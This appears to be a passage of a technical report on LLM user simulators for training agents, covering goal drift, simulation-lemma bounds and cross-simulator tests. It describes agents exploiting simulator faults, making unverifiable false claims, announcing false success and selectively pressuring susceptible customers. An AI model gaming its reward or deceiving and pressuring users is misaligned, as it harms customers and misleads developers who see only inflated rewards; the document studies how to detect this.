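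More variety does not by itself make a simulator realistic. As the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they had no human results for these tasks. UserLM-8b often added requirements that were not in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, and it left out more of the necessary information than the GPT models did. Both would lower the score whether or not real users do the same.

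On τ-bench, where the instructions are more detailed, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index of similarity to people, below GPT-4o's 71.2. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

Instructions to behave less like an assistant can also backfire. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its rate of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its rate of expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt for one model, and a better prompt might work, but the result shows that correcting one habit can make others less realistic.

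### Too forgetful of its own interests

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated customer that accepts a refund in store credit, although its instructions rule that out. This is goal drift, in which a simulator loses track of its goal or of the limits it is supposed to keep. A simulator can drift without being too cooperative, and the reverse. For example, a rude customer can still forget to insist on getting the money back.

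Mehri and colleagues read about 50 conversations by two small models and sorted the failures they found.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The simulator forgot or confused parts of its goal | 33% |
| It contradicted a fact or limit in its instructions | 23% |
| It ended the conversation too early or not at all | 21% |
| It ran out of turns before finishing | 12% |
| It concentrated on one part of the goal and neglected the rest | 11% |

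They then built a method for tracking the goal during a conversation. A language model splits the instructions into separate tasks, requirements, preferences, facts about the user, and rules for how the user should behave. After every exchange, another model updates the status of each item. A task can be incomplete, attempted or complete, and "attempted" covers cases where the agent or the system prevented the user from finishing. A behaviour rule starts as kept and changes permanently to broken the first time the simulator violates it.

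Simulators failed on roughly 10 to 40% of items on average, depending on the model and the test. They nearly always attempted the task itself. On the τ-bench shop tasks, Llama 3.3 70B attempted or completed 99.6% of its tasks but followed only 46.1% of its behaviour rules, such as acting like a private person who reveals little. On a harder set of booking tasks, the figures were 97.9% and 31.0%. In a sales conversation, a simulator like this would buy the product without showing the reluctance it was assigned. The figures for behaviour rules are the least certain, because a single lapse counts as a failure and human checkers agreed with the automatic tracking in only 72.7% of cases, compared with 91.1% for tasks.

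Larger and newer models make the same kind of mistake. In one task from Phan and colleagues, a customer who is a private person wants to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one available. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code before giving them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, playing the same customer, gave both without asking why. The larger version of Phan and colleagues' own simulator made the opposite error, refusing to identify itself and eventually asking for a transfer.

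In *τ²-Bench* (2025), an extension of τ-bench, two annotators checked each conversation for errors by a simulated user running on GPT-4.1. They found errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of shop conversations. Errors made the task impossible to complete in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of shop conversations, for example because the simulated user asked for something that contradicted its goal. In a new set of telephone-support tasks, 16% of conversations contained errors of any kind. There, the simulated user operates a simulated phone, so software keeps track of facts such as whether airplane mode is on, and the model doesn't have to remember or invent them.

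Mehri and colleagues tried to reduce goal drift in three stages. They first gave the simulator its current list of items and statuses before each reply. Next, they had a large model use this list to produce 1,000 conversations that included its reasoning about the goal, and trained smaller models on these conversations to keep track of the goal without the list. Finally, they trained the simulators with GRPO, rewarding replies that pursued the tasks and respected the user's facts, preferences and rules. On the harder booking tasks, the average success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 61.3% to 63.7% after the first stage, 72.3% after the second and 75.4% after the third.

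The gains were much smaller on the shop tasks, where the same model went from 82.0% to 83.2%. The goal-tracking method supplied both the training reward and the final score, so some of the improvement may be specific to how that method scores. A simulator that never forgot anything would also be unrealistic, because the human participants in the other studies misread and forgot instructions too. Behaviour rules remained the weak point, and the two small models still broke more than half of theirs on the shop tasks after all three stages.

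## Why training finds a simulator's weak points

An agent can benefit from a simulator's faults without recognising them. Training reinforces behaviour that earns more reward, and a simulated customer that forgets its budget or tolerates every mistake changes which ways of talking are rewarded most.

Suppose the seller, whose product costs it 60, can either offer a fair price of 80 or ask for 95 and pressure the customer by repeating that the price is final. The acceptance rates in this example are hypothetical.

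| Strategy | Profit per sale | Simulator accepts | People accept | Average reward in simulation | Average reward with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair offer at 80 | 20 | 80% | 60% | 16 | 12 |
| Pressure at 95 | 35 | 90% | 20% | 31.5 | 7 |

In simulation, pressuring customers earns almost twice as much as making the fair offer, so training produces a seller that pressures them. With real customers, that seller would earn 7 per conversation instead of 12, and four out of five would leave without buying. Its developers would see only the simulated reward, which rises from 16 to 31.5.

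The simulator would not have to match people exactly to avoid this. In simulation, pressure earns less than the fair offer as long as the simulator accepts pressure less than 16/35 of the time, or about 46%. Training would still lead to the fair offer if the simulator accepted pressure 40% of the time, twice as often as people do. Suppose another simulator accepts the fair offer 60% of the time, exactly as people do, and pressure 36% of the time. It is closer to people on both strategies, but the fair offer earns 12 with it and pressure earns 12.6, so training picks pressure. A simulator can therefore match people's acceptance rates more closely and still rank the strategies wrongly, and the ranking determines which strategy training picks.

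Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, compare several standards for simulators. The strictest requires a simulator to reproduce whole sequences of events, which is infeasible in large environments. The loosest requires it to get only the best achievable reward right, which doesn't identify the strategy that achieves it. Dann and colleagues base their theory on a standard in between, which requires the simulated average reward to be close to the real one for every policy of interest. Their example is an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly, but it is perfect for training if the static never affects the reward. In a sales conversation, a customer's typing errors might be just as irrelevant.

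If every policy's simulated average is within ε of its real average, as this standard requires, the policy that looks best in simulation has a real average at most 2ε below that of the best policy. This is because the first policy's simulated average may be up to ε too high and the second's up to ε too low.

### How errors in single replies add up

Developers can't test every policy on people, but they can compare the simulator's individual replies with people's. The usual measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference, over all sets of replies, between the probability that the simulator's reply is in the set and the probability that a person's is. It is 0 if the simulator and people give each reply equally often, and 1 if their replies never overlap. For the customer under pressure, it is 0.7, the difference between accepting 90% and 20% of the time.

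Let V be a policy's average reward, with the simulator (u) or with people (p), and let dₜ be the distance between their replies at turn t. If the reward always lies between 0 and R, then

|V(π, u) − V(π, p)| ≤ R · Σₜ E[dₜ]

The proof replaces people with the simulator one reply at a time. At first, people write all the user's messages. The simulator then writes the first reply, then the first two, and so on until it writes all of them. Each step changes who writes one reply, while the simulator still writes the user's messages before it and people still write those after it. Whatever that reply is, the expected final reward is between 0 and R. *Dynamic Treatment on Networks* (2026) gives a standard inequality, by which the average of such a number can change by at most R times the distance between the simulator's and people's distributions over that reply. Adding up the steps gives the bound.

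Bounds of this kind are called simulation lemmas. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) covers them for tasks with a fixed number of steps and a total reward between 0 and 1.

With five turns and a distance of 0.05 at each, the simulated average can be wrong by up to 0.25R. For the seller, whose highest possible reward is 35, that is 8.75. Pressure actually earns 7, so that error could make it appear to earn 15.75, more than the fair offer's 12. A simulator that is slightly wrong at each turn can therefore reverse the ranking.

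The bound describes the worst case, and the one-turn example reaches it exactly: the error is 31.5 − 7 = 24.5, which equals 0.7 × 35. In longer conversations the bound becomes too high. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains that adding a constant error at every step soon gives a total probability above 1. Thirty turns at 0.05 would give an error of 1.5R, although the error can never exceed R. If the distance is at most 0.05 after every possible history, the chance that a simulated conversation has departed from a real one is at most 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. For five turns it is at most about 23%, close to the 25% given by simple addition.

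The distance also includes differences that have no effect. If people type "ok" where the simulator writes "Yes, that works for me", the distance is 1 even if the agent responds identically to both. So developers can't get a useful guarantee by putting measured differences in wording into the formula.

### How training moves towards the errors

The bound averages dₜ over conversations that the policy produces. In the proof above, the simulator writes the user's side of those conversations up to turn t. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma in this form. If the proof replaces the replies in the opposite order, the average is over conversations with people instead, as in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023), which covers policies that depend on the whole history, as a language model's does. In both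 forms, changing the policy changes which of the simulator's errors count toward the bound.

Suppose a simulated customer behaves exactly like a real one unless the seller repeats its price three times, in which case it accepts 90% of the time instead of 20%. Before training, the seller does this in 1% of conversations, and the simulated average is too high by about 0.25. After training, the seller does it in 90%, and the average is too high by about 22, although the simulator hasn't changed. A developer who had checked the simulator against recordings of the untrained seller would have found almost nothing wrong.

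*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the error into two parts: the simulator's inaccuracy on the data it learned from, and the distance between the current policy and the one that produced those data. It also reports that some researchers keep simulated rollouts below about ten steps because errors compound. Keeping rollouts that short is hard for a sales call, where the reward often depends on how the call ends.

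Dann and colleagues show that standard reinforcement learning can be used to find a simulator's errors. They imagine an agent whose reward at each step is the simulator's error at that step. The highest total reward this agent can earn, multiplied by a constant, limits how wrong the simulator can be about any policy. They propose training such an agent deliberately, collecting real data where the errors are large, and correcting the simulator there. In their continuous-control experiments, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. With conversational agents, however, collecting those data would mean exposing people to an agent trained to behave in ways the simulator handles badly.

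A task agent is rewarded for sales or completed tasks rather than for finding errors in the simulator, so its search is more selective. It moves towards errors that raise its reward and away from those that lower it. If a simulated customer wrongly refuses a reasonable offer, the agent stops making that offer, and its developers may never find out that real customers would have accepted.

### A negotiator that did not learn to concede

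Researchers saw this happen before large language models were used as simulated users. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two players divide some books, hats and balls. Each item is worth a different number of points to each player, neither knows the other's values, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The usual way to build an agent for this game dates from 2017. Researchers first trained a model on 5,808 recorded dialogues to imitate human negotiators. They then froze one copy as the simulated user and trained another copy against it to maximise its own points.

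About 80% of the recorded dialogues ended in agreement, and the simulated user learned to agree to almost anything. In one conversation, the only hat was worth 7 of the simulated user's 10 possible points. The agent said it would take the hat and all three balls, and the simulated user replied "deal". The agent scored 8 points and the simulated user 0.

With a partner like this, conceding only loses the agent points, so it didn't learn to concede. When two copies of the trained agent negotiated with each other, both kept repeating their demands. Chawla and colleagues then had the agent negotiate with about 100 people, and 19.8% of those conversations ended without a deal.

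To fix this, they trained a new agent with the same selfish reward but used the uncompromising agent as its partner. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and gave neither side any points, so the new agent had to give something up to get any.

| Agent's training partner | No deal with people | Agent's average points | Person's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model imitating people | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 |
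| Uncompromising agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 |

The agents' own points did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so the benefit went mainly to the people they negotiated with. A failure rate of 19.8% is also not unusual, since about a fifth of the recorded negotiations between people ended without agreement. The comparison between the two agents is still informative because only the partner changed.

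The uncompromising partner helped because refusing to concede to it had a downside, as it does with people, though it was hardly a better imitation of a person. The original simulated user lacked this property even though it came from human data. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the high share of agreements in the data. Another reason may be that few of the recorded negotiators had faced an opponent who never gave way, so the model had few examples of how people respond to one.

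### Choosing the best of many strategies

A simulator whose errors were as often against the agent as in its favour would still produce inflated results. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this *simulation optimisation bias*. They worked on robots that balance a ball or a pole, and trained them on simulators with varying physical settings. If Ĵ(θ) is the average score of strategy θ across the sampled simulators, then

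E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max E[Ĵ(θ)]

with both maxima taken over all strategies. On the left is the expected score of the strategy that looks best in the sample. On the right is the best score that any strategy would have on average over all the settings. The left side is at least as large because picking the highest score also picks out favourable errors.

The effect grows with the number of strategies compared. Suppose the strategies are all equally good and the simulator's error for each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The best-looking of 10 strategies is then overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by 3.2. If every strategy has a true score of 12 and the standard deviation is 4, the best-looking of 100 will appear to score about 22 on average.

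When strategies are equally good, choosing the one that scores highest in the simulator only leads developers to expect too much of it. The choice does harm when the simulator overrates a poor strategy enough for it to beat a good one. In practice, the simulator's errors also aren't independent, because many differently worded kinds of pressure may depend on the same fault. Trying a thousand variants of one trick is then closer to having one chance of finding a large error than a thousand, but if the shared fault is large, all the variants will score well.

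Running more conversations doesn't correct a fault in the simulator. Liu and colleagues' buyer went through about 31,000 negotiations in its 60 updates, enough to average out much of the luck in individual conversations. But a fault in the simulated seller would be present in all of them, so adding more would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Muratore and colleagues instead sample more versions of the simulator, which reduces the bias, and stop training when their estimate of the remaining gap is small enough. This works to the extent that the versions have different faults.

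### What shortcuts make use of

The crudest shortcuts depend on a simulated user that yields to repetition or pressure. Zhang and colleagues list false urgency and appeals to sunk costs as tactics an agent can use to push a simulated user into a worse deal. Language models often give in easily. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate over several issues at once and found that the sellers were more accommodating than the buyers. Models that knew the other side's preferences often used that knowledge to make concessions without getting much in return.

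Models differ in how easily they concede in a negotiation. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares models with people on an index of how rigidly they hold their position. People scored between 0.64 and 0.72. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 0.008 as a buyer, but GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller, which is slightly more rigid than people. A developer therefore has to test the specific model in the role it will play.

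Other shortcuts get the simulator to reveal private facts from its instructions. In *LLM Rationalis?*, sellers running on three of OpenAI's models often disclosed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. An agent that learns which question triggers the disclosure no longer needs to bargain. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates training tasks for customer-service agents, gives its simulated user a task description that leaves out the solution, so the user can't leak it. The description must still include the user's goal.

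Predictable phrasing is a less obvious weakness, because each reply can be correct on its own. Suh and colleagues describe role-playing simulators as nearly deterministic, so an agent can learn which question reliably produces a complete and favourable answer.

An agent can also make claims that the simulated user cannot check. A person told that a product is the last one in stock can look at another shop's website, and a person told that a refund has gone through can check their bank account. A simulator usually has only its profile and the conversation, so it must either accept the claim or doubt it without evidence. Training can reinforce this tactic because models already use it sometimes. In *LLM Rationalis?*, o4-mini made up an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people, and any invented offer that improves the price will earn more reward.

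Finally, the agent may influence when the conversation ends. In Zeng and colleagues' system, the simulated user can end the conversation by signalling that its goal is met. If the reward depended on that signal, the agent could earn the reward by announcing success and saying goodbye. If the simulated user never leaves, the agent can keep pushing long after a person would have hung up.

### What a database check can close

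Zeng and colleagues base the reward on a database check that ignores automatically generated identifiers and timestamps. They prefer this to a judge model because an agent can learn to produce a convincing conversation without making the right changes to the database. A check like this prevents some shortcuts but not others.

| What the agent uses | What the check blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
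| Yielding | The user accepts an incorrect outcome | The user accepts a poor price that counts as a valid sale |
| Leaked private facts | Nothing, if the records are correct | The agent never learns to ask or bargain |
| Predictable phrasing | Nothing, if the records are correct | The agent's routine works only with this simulator |
| Claims the user can't check | The agent reports a required change it did not make | The agent invents a shortage to get a sale |
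| Control of the ending | The conversation stops before the required changes | The agent wears down a user who never leaves |

The check is strongest when developers can specify the correct outcome in advance, such as a particular flight change. They usually can't do this for a sale. The database will record a purchase at 95 whether the customer wanted the product at that price or gave in to pressure.

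Agents can exploit a predictable simulator even when the outcome is fixed and the reward is exact. Zeng and colleagues rewarded their agents based on the state of the database, and the agents still showed signs of exploiting the simulated user when its replies varied little.

### Overfitting, exploitation and manipulation

An agent *overfits* when it adapts so closely to one simulator that it does worse with other users. This can happen even if the agent hasn't learned a trick for exploiting the simulator. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator, and it earned higher rewards in simulated conversations. But people preferred it to the untrained assistant in only 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance given the margin of error. They attribute this to the difference between the conversations it trained on and those it had with people. An assistant trained only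 with users who explain themselves clearly may be unprepared for one who doesn't.

*Simulator exploitation* means that an agent has learned to raise its reward through a fault in the simulator, such as a simulated customer that always accepts an offer when it is repeated a third time. A poor result with people or a lower score with a different simulator is not enough to prove exploitation, because ordinary overfitting has the same effect. Proof also requires finding out what the agent is doing and why it works.

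*Manipulation* is defined by the means the agent uses, which may work on people as well as on simulators. In the seller example, pressure failed with people because only 20% accepted it. If 50% had accepted, it would have earned 17.5 per conversation, compared with 12 for the fair offer. If more than 12/35 of people (about 34%) accepted, training on a simulator that copied people perfectly would still lead the seller to pressure them, and the simulated reward would correctly predict the real profit.

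A more realistic simulator can therefore remove the incentive to exploit faults that people don't share, but not the incentive to exploit weaknesses that they do. An agent that learns from real users' ratings has the same incentive, since deceiving a user can raise the rating. To remove it, developers have to change what the reward measures, for example by subtracting points for false statements or by checking whether customers still want the product a week later.

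## How to tell improvement from exploitation of the simulator

A rising training reward does not show whether an agent is getting better at serving people or at exploiting its simulator. In the example of the seller who turns from fair offers to pressure, the average simulated reward rises from 16 to 31.5. The curve would look the same if the seller had learned to explain its product well. The rise is the sum of two changes:

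change in simulated reward = change in reward with people + change in the simulator's error

The error here is the average reward with simulated users minus the average reward with people. For the seller, the reward with people falls by 5 and the error grows by 20.5, so the simulated reward, which is all that developers see during training, rises by 15.5.

To tell improvement from exploitation, developers can read the conversations, test the agent with a different simulator, or test it with people. Reading is the cheapest because the conversations already exist. New simulated conversations also cost little. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) reports a price of 0.6 to 18 cents per conversation for a simulated customer, depending on the model. Suh and colleagues paid each human participant $10.

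### Reading the conversations

Comparing high-reward conversations from early and late in training can reveal exploitation. Warning signs include a sentence that the agent now uses for every product, or a simulated buyer that changes its mind without a new reason. A developer can test a suspicious sentence by generating many simulator replies to the agent's message with and without it. If the buyer accepts 90% of the time with "this is my final price" and 20% without it, the sentence is causing most of the sales. The transcript can't show whether people would react the same way.

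The simulated user's messages need checking too. Jain and Sandhu had seven models play the customer in 375 customer-service tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, a language model turned the customer's private instructions into a list of criteria, then graded the customer's behaviour against it. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer had broken its instructions.

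The most common fault was giving information too early, as when a customer opened with its name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, so it barely affects the reward. But in successful conversations with such customers, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. The much rarer fault of a customer departing from its goal lowered the success rate by about 52 points. A developer who reads only the failed conversations will therefore notice customers departing from their goals but miss the more common problem of customers giving information too early.

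Developers can't read 100,000 conversations themselves, so they use language models for much of this work, but the models miss mistakes. In the telephone-support tasks, Jain and Sandhu also used a program to check whether the customer had carried out the required steps on its simulated phone. The program found 54 conversations with a missing step, and in 20 of them the grading model had passed the customer on a criterion about that step.

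When developers use a detector in training, a lower detection rate may not mean less exploitation. *OdysSim* (2026), a project that trains models to imitate people, used a language model to spot replies aimed at pleasing the judge and subtracted reward for them. The detected rate fell from roughly 20–25% to almost zero. Some of that fall may be real, but the penalty also encourages tricks that the detector misses. Developers need a separate detector, or human readers, to find out how much.

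### Changing the simulated user

In *cross-simulator evaluation*, developers stop training the agent and test it on the same tasks with simulators it did not train with. If its gains depend on one simulator's quirks, they should shrink or disappear.

Zeng and colleagues used this method to look for what they call user-simulator hacking. They trained two agents from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The only difference was the customer's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and chooses token i with probability

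pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Lowering it exaggerates the differences between tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1.0, they have probabilities of 98.3% and 1.7% at 0.1. A customer at 0.1 therefore gives nearly the same reply whenever the agent writes the same message.

The agent trained with a low-temperature customer earned more reward, and earned it sooner, than the agent trained with a customer at a temperature of 1.0. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents at different stages of training on τ²-Bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer. With GPT-4.1, the first agent's score on the shop tasks peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it showed no such fall. The second agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or rose, and it eventually overtook the first.

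The higher training reward is not by itself evidence of exploitation. A consistent customer adds less randomness to each conversation, which makes it easier for GRPO to identify the messages that worked. The later fall in the agent's score with GPT-4.1 is better evidence, because GPT-4.1 stayed the same while the agent changed. After about step 700, the agent was learning habits that did no harm with its training customer but made it perform worse with GPT-4.1.

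Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had found phrasing that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they do not quote any. Their experiment therefore shows that the agent overfit to the simulator, and exploitation is a likely but unconfirmed cause. Overfitting could also have raised their main result, a success rate of 79.5% on τ²-Bench, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test. GPT-5, which scored 80.0%, was tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. They trained the 79.5% agent at the safer temperature of 1.0, but it could still score lower with an unfamiliar customer.

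Testing with a new simulator can also show that training made an agent worse. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, trained a small Gemma model to edit documents with a role-playing simulator, then tested it with a much larger model as the user. After training, the agent's score for matching the wording of the intended document fell from 32.2 to 26.1, and the tokens it wrote per conversation rose from 2,500 to about 4,000. On mathematics problems, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%.

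Wang and colleagues say that role-playing simulators accept flawed work and leak the solution. For the editing agent, leaking is the more plausible explanation, because the agent was rewarded for matching the intended document and not for the user's approval. The simulator could see that document, and an agent that learns to wait for the simulator to reveal pieces of it will do badly with a user who reveals less.

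### A comparison in which only the simulator changed

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant, each with a different simulator. The judges, the training method and the starting assistant were the same throughout. They built four simulators on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- The basic role-playing simulator invents the whole of the user's side from a short statement of the user's goal.
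- The real-opening simulator starts with a message that a person sent to a chatbot, then role-plays the rest.
- The persona simulator also starts with a real message, and its instructions vary, so that some users are impatient and others type carelessly.
- The learned simulator also starts with a real message, but Suh and colleagues trained it on the human side of WildChat conversations.

Each training run took about three days and 100,000 simulated conversations. Suh and colleagues then paired every assistant with every simulator, and with a second learned simulator that they used only for testing. They had trained this simulator on different WildChat conversations, mostly with newer chatbots. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

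| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

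Only comparisons within a row are fair, because a cooperative user raises every assistant's score. In the top row, the assistant trained with basic role-play scores 88.5 and the one trained with the learned simulator scores 88.7. A developer who tested only with the basic simulator would consider them equally good. With the second learned simulator, which neither assistant was trained with, their scores differ by almost 10 points. The two learned simulators come from the same kind of data, which favours the assistant trained with the first one. But this assistant also has the highest score with all three role-playing simulators, so the similar data can't be the whole explanation.

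The difference also depends on the length of the conversation. Suh and colleagues compared, turn by turn, the assistant trained with real openings and the one trained with the learned simulator. When the real-opening simulator played the user, the gap between them stayed about the same. When the learned simulator played the user, both assistants scored lower in later turns, but the one trained with real openings fell faster, so the gap widened. A test of first replies alone would have missed most of it. This widening fits the bound on the gap, in which errors in single replies add up over a conversation.

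The assistants were also tested without a simulated user on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations between people and chatbots. The assistant writes only the last reply, and judges compare it with a checklist. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items. Training raised this to 53.6% with basic role-play, 56.6% with real openings, 57.7% with personas and 61.5% with the learned simulator. The training methods ranked in the same order when the starting assistant was even smaller.

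The learned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points. The two did not clearly differ in mathematics or programming, where a good answer depends less on how the user reacts. Developers who test only on tasks with a single correct answer may therefore overlook a bad simulator.

Using a larger model for role-playing did little to improve the assistant. When Suh and colleagues rebuilt the persona simulator on a newer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the assistant's checklist score rose only from 57.7% to 59.2%, which is within the margin of error. Learned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that scored 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Most of that gain came with the largest simulator, and the assistant trained with it beat the one trained with the 14-billion version in 56.8% of comparisons. Suh and colleagues suggest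 that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but not more like a person, whereas a larger learned model imitates people's messages more closely.

Another assistant was trained without a simulator. It wrote single replies to recorded conversations, and the same judges scored them. It satisfied 61.0% of the checklist items, more than any assistant trained with role-play and about the same as the one trained with the learned simulator. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. With the second learned simulator as the user, the assistant scored 80.9, compared with 76.8 for the persona-trained assistant and 82.8 for the one trained with the learned simulator. Training with simulated users should include this control, because a simulator is only worth using if it produces a better assistant than recorded conversations do.

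### Testing with people

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person chose a topic and worked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. After each turn, they picked the better reply, explained why, and continued the conversation from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

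| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Learned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Learned simulator against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants noticed no overall benefit from training with the basic role-playing simulator, although it had raised the assistant's reward by 20 points. They often praised this assistant's complete drafts and tidy structure but found it stiff and said it used too many bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as more natural and more aware of the context, though some thought it wrote too much.

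Cross-simulator evaluation ranked the assistants correctly but exaggerated the gain from role-play training. With the second learned simulator, the assistant trained with basic role-play scored 11.9 points more than the untrained one. On WildBench, with three other judges, it beat the untrained assistant in only 55.4% of comparisons. One possible reason for the exaggeration is that the cross-simulator evaluation used the same two judges as training, so any style the assistant had learned because those judges scored it highly would still raise its score. Developers should therefore evaluate with different judges as well as a different simulator.

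The human study is strong evidence about writing assistants but weaker evidence about agents that bargain, because the participants and the assistants wanted the same outcome and nobody could lose money. Participants also compared single replies within a shared conversation, so the study didn't measure how a full conversation with each assistant would have gone. Suh and colleagues tested only the basic role-playing simulator with people, and the persona version might have done better. They also didn't catalogue which habits raised the reward without helping users. A similar study of a sales agent would need to record the price, whether the customer left without buying, and whether the customer still wanted the product later.

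### What another simulator can miss

Suppose a developer tests the pressuring seller with a second simulator that accepts pressure 80% of the time, while people accept it 20% of the time. Pressure then earns an average of 28. Fair offers earn 16 if this simulator accepts them as often as the training simulator does, so the seller appears to have improved. The test fails because the two simulators share a fault, which is a serious risk when both are agreeable language models. Even the nine unfamiliar simulators that Phan and colleagues used can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of them.

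The simulators used for training and testing can also be related in less obvious ways. Wang and colleagues trained a second simulator to behave more realistically, and the editing agent trained with it scored 34.6 instead of 26.1. They call the model that played the user in this test independent of training, but that model, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, had also written the conversations from which the second simulator learned. Some of the gain may therefore come from the agent's familiarity with the test user's behaviour.

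A good result with other simulators is a minimum requirement, but it doesn't prove that people will benefit. A bad result isn't conclusive either, because the test simulator may refuse reasonable offers or invent requirements that real users wouldn't have.

It is hard to choose a test simulator by how realistic it seems. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users who were working with agents on websites, games and documents. Some users approved broken work, some forgot their requirements, and some favoured one agent over the others. Three existing sets of realism measures detected six, five and six of the faults. None detected the favouritism, and users that approved broken work received higher combined scores than the unaltered ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built a set of measures that detected all ten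 faults, but they designed it with these gaps in mind, so it may do less well on faults they didn't plant.

Suh and colleagues found that simulators tended to produce better assistants when they resembled people in the length and meaning of their messages and in when they ended the conversation. Similarity in capitalisation and word length was not associated with better assistants.

Developers can check their tests by planting a fault in the simulator. They could make a copy of the simulator that accepts any offer on the third repetition, train an agent with it, and see whether the tests reveal what the agent has learned. If the tests miss the planted fault, a good result on the real agent is weak evidence that it has not exploited the simulator.

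### Which results to compare

The most informative plot shows the agent's score at regular points in training, with one curve for the training simulator and one for each test simulator. At least one test simulator should use a different company's model, and at least one should be trained on human conversations. A judge that had no part in training should score all the conversations. Plotting the scores by turn shows whether the agent gets worse as conversations go on. The agent's message length and the number of questions it asks can reveal a change in behaviour that the score doesn't reflect.

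It is sensible to stop training at the peak of a test curve, such as step 600 in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues. But a peak score chosen this way tends to be too high, so testing the agent on another simulator that was not used until the end gives a fairer estimate.

Human users should test at least the untrained agent and the final one. Small trials can detect only large differences. With 50 conversations and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5.

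| Score with training simulator | Score with other simulators | Result with people | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Better | The agent has improved on this kind of task |
| Rises | Rises, then falls | Not yet tested | The agent is overfitting; compare conversations from before and after the peak to look for a shortcut |
| Rises | Rises in early turns but not in later ones | Not yet tested | The agent has had too little practice with realistic follow-up messages |
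| Rises | Rises | No better | The simulators share a fault, or the judges reward a style that people don't value |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | Better | The test simulators are unrealistic |
| Rises | Rises | More sales, but also more returns and complaints | The agent has learned to pressure or deceive, and it works on people too |

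## When the learned shortcut is manipulation or deception

Manipulation can do more lasting harm than overfitting. If a manipulative tactic works on some real people as well as on the simulator, it improves the company's metrics while harming them, so the company has little commercial reason to fix it.

The seller earns 12 per conversation from fair offers and 35 from any customer who gives in to pressure. Suppose 10% of real customers always give in and the rest never do. Pressuring everyone would earn only 3.5 per conversation, so training with a realistic simulator would not lead the agent to pressure everyone. But an agent that can recognise the 10% can pressure only them and make fair offers to everyone else, which raises its average to 14.3. A trial with real people would show earnings rising by almost a fifth, and nine out of ten participants would notice nothing wrong.

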